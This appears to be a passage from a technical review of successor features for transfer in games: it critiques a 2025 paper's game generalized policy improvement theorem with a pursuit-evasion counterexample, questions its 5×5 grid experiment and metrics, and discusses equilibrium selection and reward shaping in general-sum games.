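An opponent also acts outside the learner's control, but it chooses its actions to hurt the learner. *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (Amatya, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The players take turns, and both see the full state. The learner picks an action *a*, and the opponent sees it before picking its reply *b*. As in the original setting, the reward changes from task to task, but here the opponent's best replies change with it.

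If Q* is the value when both sides play perfectly, the learner's best action is the one that maximizes the minimum of Q*(s, a, b) over *b*. Amatya and colleagues extend this to a library. Each stored entry Πᵢ is a *pair* of policies, one for each player, which they learned together on an earlier task. On a new task with weights w, the learner takes

the action a that maximizes min over b of minᵢ ψⁱ(s, a, b)·w

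This rule is called game generalized policy improvement. It takes the lowest value over the stored policies, whereas ordinary GPI takes the highest. If an action has a value of 8 under one stored pair and 2 under another, ordinary GPI uses 8 and the game version uses 2.

The theorem reflects this caution:

Q^Π(s, a, b) ≥ minᵢ Q^Πᵢ(s, a, b) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

The formula compares the learner only with the *worst* policy in the library, whereas the single-agent theorem compares GPI with the *best*. This guarantee is much weaker than Amatya and colleagues' claim that the new policy will therefore be "no worse than any of the policies" in the library. Adding a policy to the library can only lower the guarantee here, although it can only raise it in the single-agent case.

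Even the weaker guarantee fails. Suppose a pursuer closes one of two exits after one uneventful step, and the evader scores 1 if the exit that counts on the current task stays open. The east exit counted on the old task, so the stored pursuer closes it. The west exit counts on the new task, and the stored pursuer leaves it open, so the stored pair of policies is worth 1 to the evader, ignoring discounting. With exact values and only this stored pair, the theorem guarantees the evader at least 1. But a pursuer that follows the new rule closes the west exit, and the evader gets 0.

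The printed proof wrongly assumes that replacing the lowest stored value with the value of an arbitrary stored pair can only make the result smaller, when that value may be higher. It also doesn't account for the opponent's ability to find better replies than the stored ones. The paper's transfer bound relies on the same theorem, so the proof of the bound fails too.

A sound version would need the least that each of the learner's stored policies could earn on the new task against any opponent. The learner could then take the maximum of these worst-case values over its library, and the usual GPI argument would guarantee that it does at least as well as its best stored policy. Successor features do not give these values directly, because each ψ describes play against one particular opponent. The most harmful opponent depends on w, so the learner would have to store successor features for many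 opposing policies or work out how the opponent would respond on each new task.

### A pursuit game

Amatya and colleagues tested their method on a 5 × 5 grid, where an evader tries to reach an exit and a pursuer tries to catch it. The features include the distance between the players, the evader's distance from each exit, and a reward for reaching each exit. A new task moves the weights from one exit to another. Transfer didn't help in a first attempt that left out the reward for reaching an exit. The researchers then added that feature and chose the weights that gave the best transfer, so the results may be better than on independently chosen tasks.

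In the main comparison, both players trained on task 1 and then moved on to tasks whose exits were one, four and five cells from task 1's exit. The comparison method, minimax Q-learning, learned each task without successor features. The next table shows how many of nine starting positions the evader won from.

| Task | Training episodes on the task | Minimax Q-learning | Successor features |
|---|---|---|---|
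| 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 8 | 6 |

Before any training on task 2, the evader won 100 per cent of games with successor features and 55.5 per cent without. The advantage was also large at the start of task 3, but almost disappeared on task 4, whose exit is farthest from the first. After 1,000 episodes there was no advantage on any task, and on task 4 the evader with successor features won less often than the one without. With only nine starting positions, the result of one game changes the win rate by 11 percentage points.

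The result on task 2 is little evidence for or against the new rule, because the players had trained on only one earlier task by then, so taking the minimum over the stored pairs made no difference. The experiment mainly shows that forecasts from one game can be useful in a similar one.

It is also unclear whether a higher win rate means better play. Both players use the same learning method, so an evader may win often because it plays well or because the pursuer plays badly. With perfect play on both sides, the evader should win from some positions and not from others. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that the evader trained by minimax Q-learning wins from eight of the nine positions even when the pursuer has the advantage, and take this as a sign of bias. In one such position, the pursuer trained with successor features catches the evader within six moves. The six wins on task 4 could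 therefore reflect better play than the eight.

The other measures don't settle the matter. One compares each method's values with those of minimax Q-learning after 2,000 episodes, so it treats the possibly biased method as correct. By this measure, successor features begin task 2 with an error of 0.07, against 0.54. Another measures how direct the players' paths are. Its printed formula can't give a result above 1, but the paper reports values as high as 1.68.

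An exact solution would be a better benchmark. The game has only about 1,250 states (25 cells for each player and two possibilities for whose turn it is), so a computer could find perfect play for every task in moments. The researchers could then have tested each learned evader against a perfect pursuer, and each learned pursuer against a perfect evader.

*Learning to Play against Any Mixture of Opponents* (2020) studies transfer to new opponents in the same game. It transfers what the learner knows about opponents' policies, but doesn't use successor features.

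### Games that are neither cooperative nor zero-sum

In a general-sum game, each player has its own reward, and the players' interests may partly conflict. For example, drivers at a junction all want to avoid a crash, but each wants to go first. No published work appears to extend successor features and GPI to such games.

One difficulty is that a game may have more than one solution. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium has the same value. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) notes that in general-sum games the values may differ. So a player that knows everybody's new weights may still not know what the others will do.

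Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each can keep left or right. If both keep left, driver 1 gets 2 and driver 2 gets 1. If both keep right, driver 1 gets 1 and driver 2 gets 2. Otherwise they crash and get nothing. The library contains both equilibria with exact forecasts. If each driver applies GPI to its own reward, driver 1 keeps left and driver 2 keeps right, each expecting 2, and they crash. Synchronized composition would prevent this in a cooperative team, but these drivers have no common goal that would rank one equilibrium above the other, and even the total reward is 3 in both.

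The closest existing result about changing rewards covers only changes that leave the equilibria alone. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that every Nash equilibrium survives if each player i receives an extra reward of the form

γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s)

where Φᵢ is any function of the state. The extra rewards cancel from one step to the next, so over a long game their discounted sum depends only on where the player started and not on what anybody did. Old policies therefore remain solutions after such a change. Transfer to a genuinely new goal is harder because the equilibria themselves can change, and the players would need some way to agree on a new one.
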